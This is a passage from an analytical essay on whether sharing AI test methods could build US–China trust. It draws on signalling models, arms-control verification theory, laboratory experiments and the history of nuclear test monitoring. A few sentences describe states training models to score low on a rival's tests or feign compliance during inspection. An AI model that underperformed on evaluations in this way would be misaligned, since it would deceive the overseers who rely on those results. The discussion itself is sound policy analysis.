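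The political scientist Nicholas Wheeler, whom Bidgood cites, objects more generally that nothing in GRIT ensures that a state that behaves well on small matters will keep doing so when higher stakes make cheating more tempting. Osgood's 1980 revision of the rules put more emphasis on protecting the side that moves first.

Economists have studied this problem with models in which two partners choose how much to put at stake in each round, and each then cooperates or betrays the other. Watson's *Starting small and renegotiation* (1999) and *Starting Small and Commitment* (2002) assume that each partner is either "good" or "bad" and that only the partner itself knows which. A good partner would rather cooperate indefinitely than betray once, while a bad one will betray sooner or later. The main result is that two good partners can reach lasting cooperation if they start with small enough stakes,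 however pessimistic they were about each other at first. Watson gave arms reductions and troop withdrawals as examples, since countries usually make these in phases rather than agreeing to one huge cut.

An invented example shows why size matters. Suppose a state thinks there is a 0.40 chance that its rival is trustworthy. At full scale, the state gains 1 from a round of cooperation and loses 10 from a betrayal. Learning that the rival is trustworthy is worth another 5 at any scale, because the two can then cooperate for years. If an exploitative rival would betray in the first round, starting at full scale brings the state an average of 0.40 × 6 − 0.60 × 10, or −3.6, so it would do better not to cooperate at all. Starting at a tenth of the scale brings 0.40 × 5.1 − 0.60 × 1, or about 1.4, because the state learns the same thing while risking a tenth of the loss. In *Starting small in project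 choice*, Hua and Watson (2022) found the same in their model, where no trust is possible without small steps if good partners are rare enough.

This calculation assumes that an exploitative rival will cheat while little is at stake, but such a rival may prefer to wait. Suppose that it would gain 1 by cheating now, that this gain is multiplied by *g* at each step, and that the rival values anything it gets one step later at a fraction *d* of its value now. Cheating at the next step is then worth *d* × *g* today, so the rival waits whenever *d* × *g* is more than 1.

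If *d* = 0.8, an exploitative state gains by waiting to cheat only when the stakes grow by more than 25% at each step. If they quadruple, waiting is worth 3.2 times as much as cheating now, so the state behaves well for the time being. An observer then can't distinguish it from a trustworthy state, because both cooperate. If the stakes grow by only 10%, waiting is worth 0.88 times as much as cheating now, and the exploitative state cheats at once. Good conduct at the first step is therefore strong evidence of trustworthiness when growth is below 25%.

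The simple rule leaves out the benefit that the exploitative state gets from cooperation while it waits. Hua and Watson's fuller condition includes this benefit, which makes waiting more attractive. If each round of cooperation brings a tenth of what cheating would, the dividing line falls from 25% to 12.5%.

Growth this slow takes a long time to reach important stakes. If *d* is 0.8 a year and the final stakes are 100 times the first, even growth of 25% a year needs about 21 years. Holding the talks every three months wouldn't speed this up, because the exploitative state discounts less over a shorter gap, so the stakes could rise by only about 6% a meeting. The rule also covers a single large gain that comes much later. At *d* = 0.8, an exploitative state will behave well for up to 20 steps to collect a gain 100 times larger than the one it could take now.

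AI may offer a prize of that kind. A government that expects a decisive military or economic lead within a few years has every reason to cooperate fully in talks about testing until then, so its early good conduct would be very weak evidence that it can be trusted. The result depends heavily on how governments discount the future, and nobody knows the right value of *d* for Washington or Beijing. The risk that talks will collapse lowers *d*, and a one-in-five chance of collapse before the next round is enough on its own to bring it down to 0.8. Fragile talks therefore expose an exploitative state better than secure ones do, but they also give a trustworthy state less reason to invest in them.

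A slow schedule is also hard to keep. If every bad partner betrays in the first round, then a partner that cooperates in that round must be good, and the other side would rather move straight to full stakes than continue with small steps. But a bad partner that foresees this will cooperate in the first round to reach the full stakes. In *Starting Small and Commitment*, bad partners reveal themselves quickly. The 1999 paper adds a condition that allows for renegotiation, and under that condition bad partners no longer reveal themselves quickly. Governments can rarely commit to years of deliberate slowness, and leaders at summits like to announce something bigger than last time.

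In one of Hua and Watson's examples, about 38% of possible partners are good and the stakes climb for 30 rounds. No bad partner betrays until the stakes reach their maximum in round 30, so after 29 rounds of faultless cooperation, the chance that the partner is good is still about 38%.

### What cheating would mean when only methods are at stake

In these models, a betrayal is visible and ends the relationship. An exchange of test methods offers several ways to cheat, most of them hard to detect. A government could listen and contribute nothing, or hand over an outdated test and keep the current one. It could describe the tasks correctly but leave out the elicitation methods that make models perform well on them, so that the rival underestimates its own models. It could also use the rival's tests to train a model for attacks, or to teach a model to score low on those tests in a future inspection.

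The rival would notice the last of these and might notice the first by trying the test on its own models, but it would have little chance of detecting the others. An exploitative state can therefore take a small gain now, by secretly training on the tests it receives, and still appear cooperative while it waits for a larger one. This makes the absence of visible betrayal even weaker evidence of good faith than the waiting calculation implies.

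The two governments could make the first stage more informative by adding a small promise that each can see the other keep or break. They might agree to run a shared test by a certain date on a model that anyone can download, and then compare scores. Either side could repeat the other's run, and neither would reveal anything about its secret models. An exploitative state would probably keep such an easy promise if it expected more valuable exchanges to follow. But a state that misreported even this result would expose its dishonesty while the other had little at stake.

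Trial runs can add to what a well-made test already shows about its designers' competence. Rauch and Watson (1999), in *Starting Small in an Unfamiliar Environment*, studied firms that place a trial order with a supplier in a developing country to learn whether it can handle a large one. A joint exercise with a harmless model could similarly show whether the other side's testers can run a difficult evaluation. This would be useful to know later, because even an honest report is unreliable if the testers don't know how to bring out a model's abilities.

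Gradual steps may do more for trust in reports than for trust in intentions. Hua and Watson cite work by Atakan, Koçkesen and Kubilay (2020) on senders who repeatedly give advice without giving anything up to send it. When the sender's interests differ greatly from the receiver's, starting with small matters is the only equilibrium arrangement. For AI, that would mean first asking a rival for minor reports and relying on its word about dangerous abilities only much later. Sharing a method alone doesn't begin this process, because a method contains no report about any model.

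### Whether a shared method would make inspection easier

The remaining argument is not about the rival's intentions. Coe and Vaynman (2019) point out in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* that a state does not need to trust its rival if it can detect cheating fast enough to respond. They ask why states so seldom arrange this, given how much money both sides would save by not arming.

In their model, monitoring must meet two requirements. It must reveal enough that a state which secretly armed would probably be caught, but not so much that the monitoring state would rather use what it has learned, by attacking or building up its own forces, than keep to the deal. If catching cheating takes more monitoring than the monitored state can safely allow, no agreement is possible. Without this second problem, the two sides would always reach a deal, however strong the temptation to cheat, because the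 state that might arm could allow as much monitoring as was needed.

Coe and Vaynman's clearest example is Iraq, which had suspended its programmes for weapons of mass destruction by 1996 but went on obstructing the most intrusive inspections. They attribute this to a fear that the United States would use what inspectors saw to help overthrow Saddam Hussein. The inspections therefore never reassured the outside world, which contributed to the war of 2003. Between the two world wars, by contrast, the great powers managed to limit large warships because each could count the others' ships by spying, without inspectors.

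AI models look more like the Iraqi case than the naval one. Coe and Vaynman contrast warships with cyber weapons, which are not large physical objects and are hard to tell apart from civilian technology. Vaynman and Volpe (2023) note in *Dual Use Deception* that almost all technology has both civilian and military uses to some degree. A single AI model may both write software for a bank and search for flaws in a rival's networks. A state would probably need its rival's cooperation to check the rival's claims about such a model.

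A shared method could help by reducing how much access inspectors need. Inspectors with no agreed test have to explore, trying their own prompts and tools and asking for records of how the developer trained the model. Suppose that, on a scale from 0 to 10, they need access of 8 to have a good chance of catching a false report, but the inspected state can safely allow only 5, so no deal is possible. If the two sides had already agreed on the tasks, the tools and the token limit, the inspectors might need only 4. That would make a deal possible even if neither side thought any better of the other.

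The Open Skies Treaty, which let countries fly unarmed observation aircraft over each other's territory, worked partly on this principle. According to Bucknall and colleagues, the aircraft could carry only certified sensors with a resolution fixed in advance, and the observed country could inspect the aircraft before the flight. The agreed limits on sensors restricted what the flights could reveal.

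Bucknall and colleagues also distinguish between evaluating a system, which uncovers new information about it, and verifying a claim already made about it. Verification can be less revealing because the parties can restrict it to facts they all already know, but it needs a precise claim. "Our models are safe" is too vague to verify, whereas the claim that a certain model gets no further than step 10 of The Last Ones with 100 million tokens is either true or false, and both sides can understand it only if they know the test. This need to know the test is the best theoretical reason for sharing methods early, and it would hold even if every state shared them.

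Lower cost, however, is a poor reason to share evaluation methods. Coe and Vaynman leave the budget for inspectors out of their model because it is usually negligible next to the cost of arming or war. A shared method affects the trade-off in their model only if it makes monitoring less revealing or more likely to catch cheating.

Sharing methodology could also have the opposite effect, because a state that knows the test in advance can prepare for it, for instance by training a model to fail those particular tasks. To guard against this, inspectors would want to vary the tasks, try their own prompts and examine how the developer trained the model. The access they need might then rise from 4 back to 7, again more than the inspected state can allow.

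Other parts of the trade-off do not change. Coe and Vaynman stress that the danger of an inspection depends on which other secrets are near the thing inspected. Even with a perfect test, inspectors would have to confirm that the model they are testing is the one the rival uses. That could take them into data centres, where Bucknall and colleagues warn they might learn about the hardware and its weaknesses. The test result can be sensitive too. A precise score on a cyber test reveals how well the inspected state could attack, so that state would prefer to confirm only that the score is below an agreed limit.

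When two states design a test or other verification tool together, either could build in a hidden weakness and use it later to feign compliance. Bucknall and colleagues suggest developing such tools in the open and paying outsiders to find flaws. That may work for the software that runs a test and records the result, but publishing the tasks would let every developer train on them. The two governments would therefore have to share the tasks with each other and keep them secret from everyone else.

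These gains also depend on an agreement that doesn't yet exist. If two states share methods but promise nothing about their models, neither has any commitments to monitor, and the inspected state's main worry is still what the other government will do with whatever its inspectors learn. A narrow test limits what they can learn, but only if the inspected state can keep the inspectors to that test.

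## Experiments on how people and governments respond to cheap and costly signals

According to the signalling argument, a message that requires no sacrifice should not change how its audience views the sender, while a sacrifice that an exploitative sender would avoid should improve that view. Researchers have tested both predictions, mostly with students playing games for small sums of money. People often respond more than predicted to messages that require no sacrifice, and suspicious observers often respond less than predicted to sacrifices.

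### Promises between players who could both gain

Talk helps people cooperate in social dilemmas, games in which each player does better by being selfish but all do better if everybody cooperates. Sally's *Conversation and Cooperation in Social Dilemmas* (1995) pooled 35 years of experiments and found that cooperation rose significantly when players could talk. Researchers who pooled 45 results in 2010 put the average effect at about one standard deviation, which psychologists consider large. It was 1.21 for face-to-face discussion and 0.46 for written messages. *Institutions and cooperation*, which draws on six decades of studies and nearly 230,000 participants, compared nine features of such games and found that talk and sanctions raised cooperation the most.

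*The Sources of the Communication Gap* (He, Offerman and van de Ven, 2015) reports an experiment in which meeting in person raised cooperation by 56 percentage points. It attributes roughly 74% of this gain to players judging how cooperative the other person was and acting on that judgement. This is encouraging for MacCarthy and Schonander's proposal that government experts meet regularly. But the players were judging the person who would make the decision. An American engineer may judge a Chinese counterpart correctly and still not know what Beijing will do with its models.

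The assurance game is a closer match for two wary rivals. The game theorist Robert Aumann argued in 1990 that talk should fail to secure cooperation in some of these games. If each player wants the other to cooperate regardless of what they plan to do themselves, both will promise to cooperate, and their promises will give no information about their plans.

*Self-Serving Cheap Talk* (Charness, 2000) tested this claim on 252 people in Barcelona. Players chose between a safe option and a cooperative one. If both cooperated, each earned 90 pesetas (about 60 US cents at the time), and if both played safe, each earned 70. If only one cooperated, that player got 50, 10 or nothing, depending on the version, and the partner got 80. In some sessions, one player in each pair first told the other in writing which option they intended to choose. Partners changed at random between rounds and never learned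 each other's identity.

*When Are Nash Equilibria Self-Enforcing?* (Clark, Kay and Sefton, 1997) reports a similar experiment on 160 people in Manchester, in which both players announced their intentions at the same time by computer. The experiment compared two games. In one, the safe option paid the same whatever the partner did, so a player who meant to play safe had no reason to mislead anyone. In the other, the kind Aumann had in mind, a player who meant to play safe earned more if the partner cooperated, and so had a reason to mislead them.

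| Experiment | Both cooperated, without messages | Both cooperated, with messages |
|---|---|---|
| Charness: note sent before choosing | 16% | 86% |
| Charness: note sent after choosing (one version of the game) | 13% | 38% |
| Charness: each player gains by cheating | Not tested | 2% |
| Clark and colleagues: no reason to mislead | 2% | 70% |
| Clark and colleagues: Aumann's kind of game | 5.5% | 18.5% |

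Charness's main result contradicts Aumann. The notes worked about equally well in all three versions, including one in which cooperating is the better choice only if the partner is more than 87.5% likely to cooperate. The Manchester results mostly support Aumann. The players agreed to cooperate 130 times in Aumann's kind of game, but both kept the agreement only 32 times. Messages also increased the share of rounds in which one player cooperated alone, from 27% to 47%.

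Charness used the Manchester payoffs with players in Barcelona and notes from one side only, and both players cooperated 84% of the time, so the payoffs don't explain the disagreement. Charness suggested that simultaneous messages may be harder to interpret, that people may believe a handwritten note more readily than a computer message, or that the players in Barcelona may have expected more of each other. If details this small can move cooperation from 18.5% to 84%, nobody can predict from these games how two governments would respond to cheap signals.

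Two of Charness's variations are more useful for thinking about governments. In one, senders chose their move before writing the note, and receivers knew this. After notes announcing cooperation, players cooperated in 3 of 46 choices in one group and in all 60 in another. A government that describes its tests to a rival may well have already decided how it will use its models, which would put it in a similar position to these senders.

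In the other variation, each player earned most by cheating. Senders announced cooperation in 71 of 90 notes but cooperated in only seven of those 71 cases. Receivers mostly ignored the notes.

The assurance games did not test the main worry about a rival, which is that it would rather exploit the other side than cooperate. Both players could see that joint cooperation paid each of them best, so they only had to wonder whether the partner would risk cooperating. American officials who distrust China have both worries. The game that rewarded cheating comes closer to testing the fear of exploitation, and talk had almost no effect in it.

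The free messages in these experiments were also statements about what the sender would do next. Charness and Dufwenberg, in *Promises and Partnership* (2006), explain the effect of such statements partly by guilt, since people dislike letting down someone whose expectations they have raised. A description of a cyber test contains no promise about how a government will behave, so whoever writes it has no promise to feel guilty about breaking. The experiments therefore support exchanging promises about testing more than they support exchanging methods alone.

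### Threats between opponents

Cheap talk can also influence people whose interests conflict. In an experiment reported in *Can Cheap Talk Deter?* (Tingley and Walter, 2011), a defender faced eight challengers in turn. Each challenger decided whether to attack, and the defender decided whether to fight back. A defender had a one-in-three chance of being strong, meaning that it earned more by fighting than by giving way. Otherwise it was weak and earned more by giving way. Challengers didn't know which kind they faced, but could see how the defender had responded to earlier attacks.

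Players went through this sequence five times without messages. Defenders could then send each challenger a private message saying whether they would fight. Since strong and weak defenders both want to scare challengers off, both should threaten, and challengers should ignore the threats. But 83% of the first challengers attacked when defenders had to stay silent, and only 38% attacked after a threat.

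The effect of threats faded with later challengers. It was still large for the second challenger if the first had stayed away, because the second, like the first, had not yet seen how the defender responded to an attack. In that situation, every second challenger attacked in the silent version, compared with 52% after a threat. From the third challenger on, threats reduced attacks only if the defender had already backed down, and then only slightly.

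After making a threat, the same defenders were also 16% more likely on average to fight the first challenger, though with only 16 defenders this could be chance. The rounds with messages always came after the silent ones, so experience may explain part of the change on both sides.

Tingley and Walter favor the explanation that some players didn't fully understand the game. A skilled defender would make a threat at the start, so an early threat showed that the defender knew how to play. Like the AI talks that Sheehan has in mind, the threat gave the listener information about the speaker's competence, not its intentions.

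### Small first steps when some players are exploitative

The experiment closest to the proposal to start small is in *Signaling Under the Security Dilemma* (Yoder and Haynes, 2020). It tested Kydd's model of reassurance on 321 people at Purdue University, nearly all undergraduates, who could not talk to each other. A computer assigned each player to be either trustworthy or exploitative. In the last round, a trustworthy player earned $1 if both cooperated and 67 cents for exploiting a cooperative partner. These amounts were reversed for an exploitative player. Each pair first played a round whose stakes ranged from one-fifth to twice those of the last round. Players knew their own type and the chance, from one-third to two-thirds, that their partner was trustworthy.

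As Kydd's model predicts, a cooperative first move at low stakes was weak evidence that the player was trustworthy. Roughly half of all players were trustworthy, and they made just under 60% of the cooperative first moves at the smallest stakes and nearly 85% at the largest. Seeing a partner cooperate should therefore have multiplied the odds that the partner was trustworthy by less than 1.5 at the smallest stakes and by almost 6 at the largest.

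In the earlier assurance game example, a state that put the chance of a trustworthy rival at 0.40 needed evidence that would multiply the odds by more than 3 before it could safely cooperate. By the Purdue figures, the smallest first step would provide much weaker evidence than that. An exchange of test methods would probably provide even weaker evidence, because an exploitative player in the laboratory had to give up some money to look trustworthy even at the smallest stakes.

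Many trustworthy players, however, didn't dare take larger first steps. Pairs of trustworthy players were most likely to cooperate in the last round when the first step was medium-sized, but even then they did so only slightly more than 40% of the time. When players started with a two-thirds chance that their partner was trustworthy, the highest rate was 54%, although the model predicts that all such pairs will cooperate.

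Initial distrust hurt cooperation more than Kydd expected. He had argued that trustworthy states can reassure each other however suspicious they are at first, provided they choose suitable stakes. But when players started with only a one-third chance of having a trustworthy partner, pairs of trustworthy players failed to cooperate in the last round 60% to 80% of the time, even after a moderate first step.

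Some of this caution was a mistake. Trustworthy players defected in the first round in 43.4% of cases where cooperating was the better choice. In one condition with high initial trust, cooperating at the start earned an average of 91 cents, compared with 65 cents for defecting. Defectors were also slower to trust. When their partner cooperated in the first round, they raised their estimate that the partner was trustworthy by 0.19, compared with 0.25 for first-round cooperators. The defectors then guessed their partner's type correctly 65% of the time, and the cooperators 79%. Yoder and Haynes conclude that only some people are disposed to assume the worst, so the success of a first step depends partly on who is in office.

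Starting small works better when the players are merely nervous. In *One Step at a Time* (Ye et al., 2020), students played in groups where everybody had to contribute for anyone to benefit. Groups whose stakes rose slowly coordinated better at high stakes than groups that started with high stakes. Every member wanted the joint effort to succeed, so the small early rounds only had to overcome fear, not expose anyone who was waiting for a better chance to cheat.

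### Costly gestures and suspicious audiences

These findings favour the sceptics of free sharing, but their alternative has problems too. They would wait for an act too damaging for an exploitative China to imitate, and such an act is useful only if Americans recognise it.

In *Are Costly Signals More Credible?*, Quek (2016) ran three experiments to isolate the effect of a signal's cost from the other factors present in real disputes. In line with the theory, more determined senders were more willing to pay a sunk cost to show their determination. Receivers didn't respond as the senders expected. A government could therefore make a real sacrifice and wrongly assume that its rival had understood it.

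Later experiments gave a more favourable result. When Quek compared sunk, tied-hands, instalment and reducible costs, all four made a signal more credible if the cost was high. Only reducible costs, which senders can recover later, also did so when the cost was low. This is the most useful finding here for designing a low-cost first step. Two governments could, for instance, each set aside some computing capacity for a joint test and get it back after running the test as agreed. This might not convince a suspicious rival, because an exploitative government could recover the cost just as easily by keeping a minor promise.

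The public seems to judge friendly and hostile acts by different standards. *Quick on the Draw* reports a survey experiment in which a representative sample of Americans saw another state's mobilisation of a small part of its army as a sign of hostility, but didn't see the removal of even a large part as a friendly gesture. According to Kydd, Gorbachev's withdrawals did reassure suspicious observers, but those observers watched a series of withdrawals over several years, while a survey respondent reads about one.

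People's existing beliefs about a rival also affect how they interpret its costly signals. Kertzer, Rathbun and Rathbun's *Price of Peace* (2020) reports two survey experiments on the American public about the 2015 agreement that limited Iran's nuclear programme. A costly signal was most likely to change the minds of those who needed reassurance least, so it pushed opinion further apart. A costly Chinese signal on AI testing might similarly reassure Americans who already favour talks but not those who expect China to cheat.

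Prior belief also helps explain why talk alone worked so well in Barcelona and a troop withdrawal worked so badly in an American survey. The Barcelona players faced an anonymous stranger with an obvious reason to cooperate, while the survey respondents were judging a foreign state's army. Washington and Beijing are much closer to the second situation, so the success of talk between strangers is poor evidence that sharing that requires no sacrifice would work between them.

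### What officials paid attention to

Government archives show how officials judged a real rival. In *The Credibility of Public and Private Signals* (2019), Katagiri and Min analysed more than 18,000 declassified documents from the Berlin crisis of 1958 to 1963, when the Soviet Union was trying to force Western troops out of the city. They statistically compared what the Soviets said and did with how the White House rated Soviet resolve. Material actions influenced the White House most, followed by private statements and then public ones, which contained more noise.

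The ranking of the two kinds of statement fits poorly with Fearon's argument that public commitments make a leader's words credible, and it gives some support to confidential technical talks. But the officials were judging whether the Soviets would stand firm, and private statements of resolve, such as Germany's in 1876, are easier to believe than private reassurances.

Yarhi-Milo's *In the Eye of the Beholder* (2013) compares how leaders and intelligence services judged adversaries in three cases: Britain's view of Nazi Germany, and the Carter and Reagan administrations' views of the Soviet Union. Leaders relied heavily on their personal impressions of the other side's leaders, while intelligence services paid most attention to the adversary's military capabilities. Neither group weighed costly signals quite as theorists recommend. Quek also notes that policymakers rarely mention the logic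 of sunk costs when they send such signals.

An exchange of methods between engineers would offer little to the president or to intelligence analysts. The president would not be in the room to form an impression, and analysts would probably care more about how many advanced chips China has, or what its models can do, than about how it designs its tests. The engineers would have to pass their good opinion of each other up through both governments before it could affect a decision. Summit meetings such as those between Trump and Xi in 2026 are more likely to change a leader's view of a rival, though personal impressions can easily be wrong. Neville Chamberlain came away from meeting Hitler in 1938 believing that Hitler would keep his word.

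Tingley and Walter cite two studies that each cover many conflicts. Anne Sartori's 2005 study of military disputes between 1816 and 1993 found that diplomacy could change an adversary's mind about fighting only if the sender had already established its credibility by using force. Clayton Thyne's 2006 study of civil wars found that negotiations were more likely to fail if one side had sent cheap hostile signals. Cheap signals may therefore do harm more easily than good, as the survey on troop movements would suggest.

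### From students to governments

Players in the laboratory had very little money at stake. They went home with about $10 on average in Barcelona and about £8 in Manchester, and a student who wrongly trusted a stranger's note lost less than a dollar. A government that wrongly trusts a rival's account of its cyber models could leave its own power grid exposed. Larger stakes made the trustworthy players at Purdue more cautious, and they should do the same to governments.

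Relying on student samples is a bigger problem for some findings than for others. Yoder and Haynes expect policymakers to be more experienced and more consistent than undergraduates, so patterns that appear even among students, such as the weakness of cheap first steps, should also hold for officials. They are less confident about how often cooperation would fail, because more rational players might come closer to Kydd's optimistic predictions. They also cite research showing that students and military officers gather information and make decisions differently.

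Experience would probably weaken the effect of cheap talk. If Tingley and Walter are right that threats worked because some players didn't understand the game, threats should work less well between governments with professional diplomats. However, Tingley and Walter suspect that leaders vary in skill almost as much as students do. Threats in their experiment also lost most of their effect once challengers could see how a defender had behaved. That is a firmer reason to expect a small effect between the United States and China, which have watched each other for decades.

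The Purdue players also knew the exact chance that their partner was trustworthy, and they could see every payoff and every move. Government officials have to estimate all of these, and their colleagues estimate them differently.

Players in these experiments couldn't spy on their partners, but a government can compare what a rival says with what its own intelligence agencies find. This should make lying riskier and honest reports more valuable, though only where the agencies can observe what the rival is reporting. Satellites that can photograph tanks leaving Germany can't show how an unreleased AI model scored on a test.

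## Nuclear test detection, where shared methods came before inspection

An underground nuclear explosion is easier to observe from abroad than an AI model, because it shakes the ground thousands of kilometres away. American and Soviet scientists spent three decades discussing how to record and interpret that shaking, and in 1988 each country let the other measure an explosion at its test site. MacCarthy and Schonander had this kind of Cold War cooperation in mind when they proposed sharing AI test methods. The example favours their proposal, since other technical exchanges, such as those on biological weapons, led to no verification.

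In this history, a "test" is a nuclear explosion, which the two sides wanted to limit. The counterpart of an AI evaluation is the method for detecting and measuring the explosion.

### Agreement in 1958, dispute in 1959

From 1946 the United States refused any arms agreement without a working system of control, while the Soviet Union wanted a ban first. In March 1958 the Soviet government announced that it was halting nuclear tests, which put pressure on Washington to respond. According to the National Security Archive, President Eisenhower agreed to a conference of scientists on monitoring before deciding on a moratorium. The conference, like an exchange of AI test methods, committed neither side to limits.

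Scientists from four Western and four Eastern countries met in Geneva that July and August. They agreed on four ways to detect explosions: sound waves, radioactive debris, radio signals and seismic waves. Only seismic waves would reveal a deep underground test, and small explosions are hard to tell from earthquakes. The Western scientists calculated that identifying explosions of one kiloton (equivalent to 1,000 tons of TNT) would require about 650 stations worldwide, while the Soviets proposed 100. The two sides then settled for reliable identification above five kilotons, and the Soviets accepted 160 to 170 land stations, including 15 to 20 on their own territory.

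The scientists shared data as well as methods. The Western delegation used more than 200 observations of nuclear explosions to show that Soviet theory exaggerated the distance at which sound waves could be useful for detection. It also presented seismic records from Rainier, a 1.7-kiloton American explosion that was then the only underground test available. Nobody had to describe how a weapon worked. The Soviets accepted foreign observers on some sampling flights and inspections of suspicious sites, but they would give up nothing unless a treaty followed.

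The talks nevertheless changed some opinions about Soviet intentions. Scoville told CIA readers in *Policing a Nuclear Test Ban* that many American delegates had suspected the Soviets wanted to keep testing secretly while the West stopped. By the end, every Western representative he discussed this with thought otherwise. He reasoned that a government planning to cheat would have welcomed the Western suggestion to look only for larger explosions, but the Soviets had pressed for a system that could detect small ones.

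This is direct evidence that negotiating a method can build trust in intentions. The reasoning fits signalling theory, because a strict method hurts a cheating state more than an honest one. But Scoville also reported that the 100 stations the Soviets proposed could not have distinguished one-kiloton explosions from earthquakes. A government that meant to cheat might have liked a strict standard with a network too weak to enforce it.

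New data soon called the agreement on methods into question. In October 1958 the United States set off seven more underground explosions, five of which produced useful seismic records. According to the U.S. State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation Among Principals of Geneva Test Group*, James Fisk, who had chaired the Western scientists, called these data considerably more reliable than Rainier's. The data suggested that small explosions were harder to identify than the experts had believed. Soviet diplomats refused for months to consider them, and Soviet scientists did not return to Geneva to discuss them until November 1959.

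*Science and Politics in Early Nuclear Test Ban Negotiations*, by the historian Barth, describes how the American and Soviet delegations drew different conclusions from the same explosions. The Americans related seismic magnitude *M* to explosive yield *Y*, in kilotons, by *M* = 3.65 + log *Y*. The Soviets left out the smaller explosions, recalculated some magnitudes and got *M* = 4.2 + ⅔ log *Y*. The formulas agree at about 45 kilotons, but for one kiloton the American formula gives a magnitude of 3.65 and the Soviet formula gives 4.2. By the American estimate, about 25,000 earthquakes a year were stronger than a one-kiloton explosion. The Soviets eventually put the number at 3,000, which made a ban look much easier to police.

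The scientists also argued over whether the Americans' seismograph met the 1958 specifications, and over a theory that exploding a bomb in a huge cavern could weaken its seismic signal 300-fold. They divided by nationality on each question. The American physicist Hans Bethe supported arms control but defended the cavern theory, which threatened the test ban. Barth found no evidence that either delegation was arguing in bad faith.

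The trust that the experts had built in the method in 1958 broke down when new numbers affected what their governments wanted. The 1963 treaty banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, but not underground.

### Twenty years of common formats

After an expert meeting in 1973, Swedish researchers Ola Dahlman and Hans Israelsson concluded that occasional conferences would produce nothing concrete. Sweden proposed a standing body, and in July 1976 the disarmament conference in Geneva created the Group of Scientific Experts. *The GSE Story* (Console, 2025), an account by an Italian member, lists the United States among the countries at the first session. The Soviet Union joined soon afterwards.

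The group first agreed on what seismic stations should report. Every station would routinely send "Level I" data, a few measurements of each signal such as its arrival time, amplitude and frequency. Stations would send "Level II" data, mainly full recordings, only on request for events of particular interest. In the 1970s the experts expected countries to send their reports by telex, at about 80 bits a second.

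Three large trials followed. In 1984 countries exchanged mainly Level I data through the world's weather communication network. In 1991 they exchanged both levels for seven weeks, using experimental data centres in Australia, the Soviet Union, Sweden and the United States. According to the Conference on Disarmament, 34 countries took part. In January 1995 the group began a third trial, using a prototype of a single international data centre in Virginia. More than 50 countries eventually took part.

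These trials took money and staff but exposed few military secrets, because most of the events were natural earthquakes. Later, in August 1986, the Soviet Union proposed exchanging the more revealing Level II data, 17 months after Mikhail Gorbachev became Soviet leader.

For 18 years the group's work led to no treaty and no inspections. The CTBTO, the Vienna body that prepares for the 1996 test ban to take effect, credits the group with keeping the idea of a ban alive when governments lacked the will to negotiate one. Talks opened in 1994. *NORSAR and the Nuclear Test Ban*, by the group's scientific secretary and two colleagues (Ringdal, Mykkeltveit and Kværna), says the negotiators then drew heavily on the group's results. The three were describing their own work, but the CTBTO also took over software that the group's prototype centre had developed and tested, which is firmer evidence.

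### American seismometers in Kazakhstan

In August 1985 Gorbachev stopped Soviet nuclear tests and invited the United States to do the same. The Reagan administration declined, arguing that nobody could verify such a halt. Thomas Cochran, a physicist at the Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), an American environmental group, wanted to answer that objection by putting seismic stations around both countries' test sites. In Columbia University's *Interview with Thomas B. Cochran* (2026), Cochran recalls drafting identical letters to Reagan and Gorbachev. That approach failed because a Soviet diplomat insisted that the letters also urge Reagan to join the moratorium.

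Scientists secured an agreement after the letters had failed. Cochran presented the plan at a workshop in Moscow in May 1986, and the physicist Evgeny Velikhov consulted the Soviet government over a weekend before signing for the Soviet Academy of Sciences. The Natural Resources Defense Council's *Nuclear Test Ban Verification Project Status Report* (1986) gives the terms as three stations around the main test site in each country. The group quickly raised $1 million from American foundations, according to *Adventures in Nuclear Arms Control* (2021). American seismologists reached Kazakhstan on 9 July, six weeks after the signing. That day, the Soviet leadership formally endorsed the agreement in a decision titled *On building seismic stations in close vicinity to the USSR and USA* (1986).

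The Soviet Union did much more than share a method when it let foreigners take measurements 100 to 200 kilometres from a nuclear test site. The Los Angeles Times' *Seismology Experts* described these as the first independent measurements of their kind on Soviet soil. Allowing them would have hurt a government planning secret tests more than an honest one, so it came close to meeting Spence's condition for an informative signal.

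But there were no Soviet explosions to record at first, so the seismograms the Americans showed in Moscow in July contained only earthquakes. The Soviet Union resumed testing in February 1987, and in June the two sides agreed on five new stations more than 1,000 kilometres from the test site, according to *Nuclear Test Ban Verification Agreements Yield New Seismic Data* in Physics Today. The Soviet Union may have found it easier to allow stations close to the site while there were no tests to measure.

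Cochran told the Los Angeles Times in *Gear Put in Desert to Supply Data to Soviets* that the project was a way "to call the bluff of both parties". Its clearest early effect was in Congress, where the House of Representatives voted in August 1986 to stop American tests above one kiloton as long as the Soviets did the same. Christopher Paine, who helped design the measure as a congressional aide, calls the vote "an absolute shock to the system" in Columbia University's *Christopher Paine Oral History*. The Senate did not follow until 1992.

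In 1987, members of Congress proposed 12 official American seismic stations in the Soviet Union. The White House rejected the plan while complaining that seismologists had no hard data from there. Van der Vink and Paine (1993), in *The Politics of Verification*, cite this as evidence that the administration did not want the data.

### Why an agreed method needed a known explosion

The Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974 limited underground tests to 150 kilotons, about ten times the yield of the Hiroshima bomb. Neither the United States nor the Soviet Union ratified it at the time, but both said they were observing it. Throughout the 1980s the US government nevertheless accused the Soviet Union of "likely" violations.

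The accusation depended largely on geology. Hot rock deep under the Nevada test site absorbs seismic waves, while the rock under Kazakhstan lets more of their energy through. The same explosion therefore looks larger in Kazakhstan. American experts had derived their formula from explosions in Nevada and the Sahara, where the rock has similar properties, so they had to correct it for Soviet sites. For an 80-kiloton test in Alaska in 1965, the Nevada formula gave a yield of 300 kilotons.

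In the American formula of 1959, magnitude rises by 1 whenever yield increases tenfold. If waves from the Soviet site arrive 0.3 of a magnitude stronger, a legal 120-kiloton explosion would look like one of about 240 kilotons without a correction, and 170 with half the necessary correction. In 1977 a US Air Force panel recommended a correction only about half as large as the seismic evidence suggested, because it was anxious not to underestimate Soviet tests. Evernden and Marsh (1987), in *Yields of US and Soviet Nuclear Tests*, attributed the false charges of cheating to a failure to account for geology. Van der Vink and Paine report that with the best estimate of the correction, the Soviet readings were consistent with explosions of 150 kilotons or less.

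The matter could be settled by calibration, which means measuring an explosion whose yield is already known. The treaty's original protocol required each government, on ratification, to hand over the yields of two past tests for each geologically distinct area. The United States did not seek ratification, so the exchange did not happen until June 1988. For 14 years the two sides shared a method but lacked the results they needed to interpret it.

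President Reagan wanted a different method, called CORRTEX. Engineers lower an electrical cable into a hole beside the bomb. The shock wave from the explosion crushes the cable from the bottom up, and instruments on the surface record how quickly it shortens. Engineers then calculate the yield from that speed and the properties of the rock.

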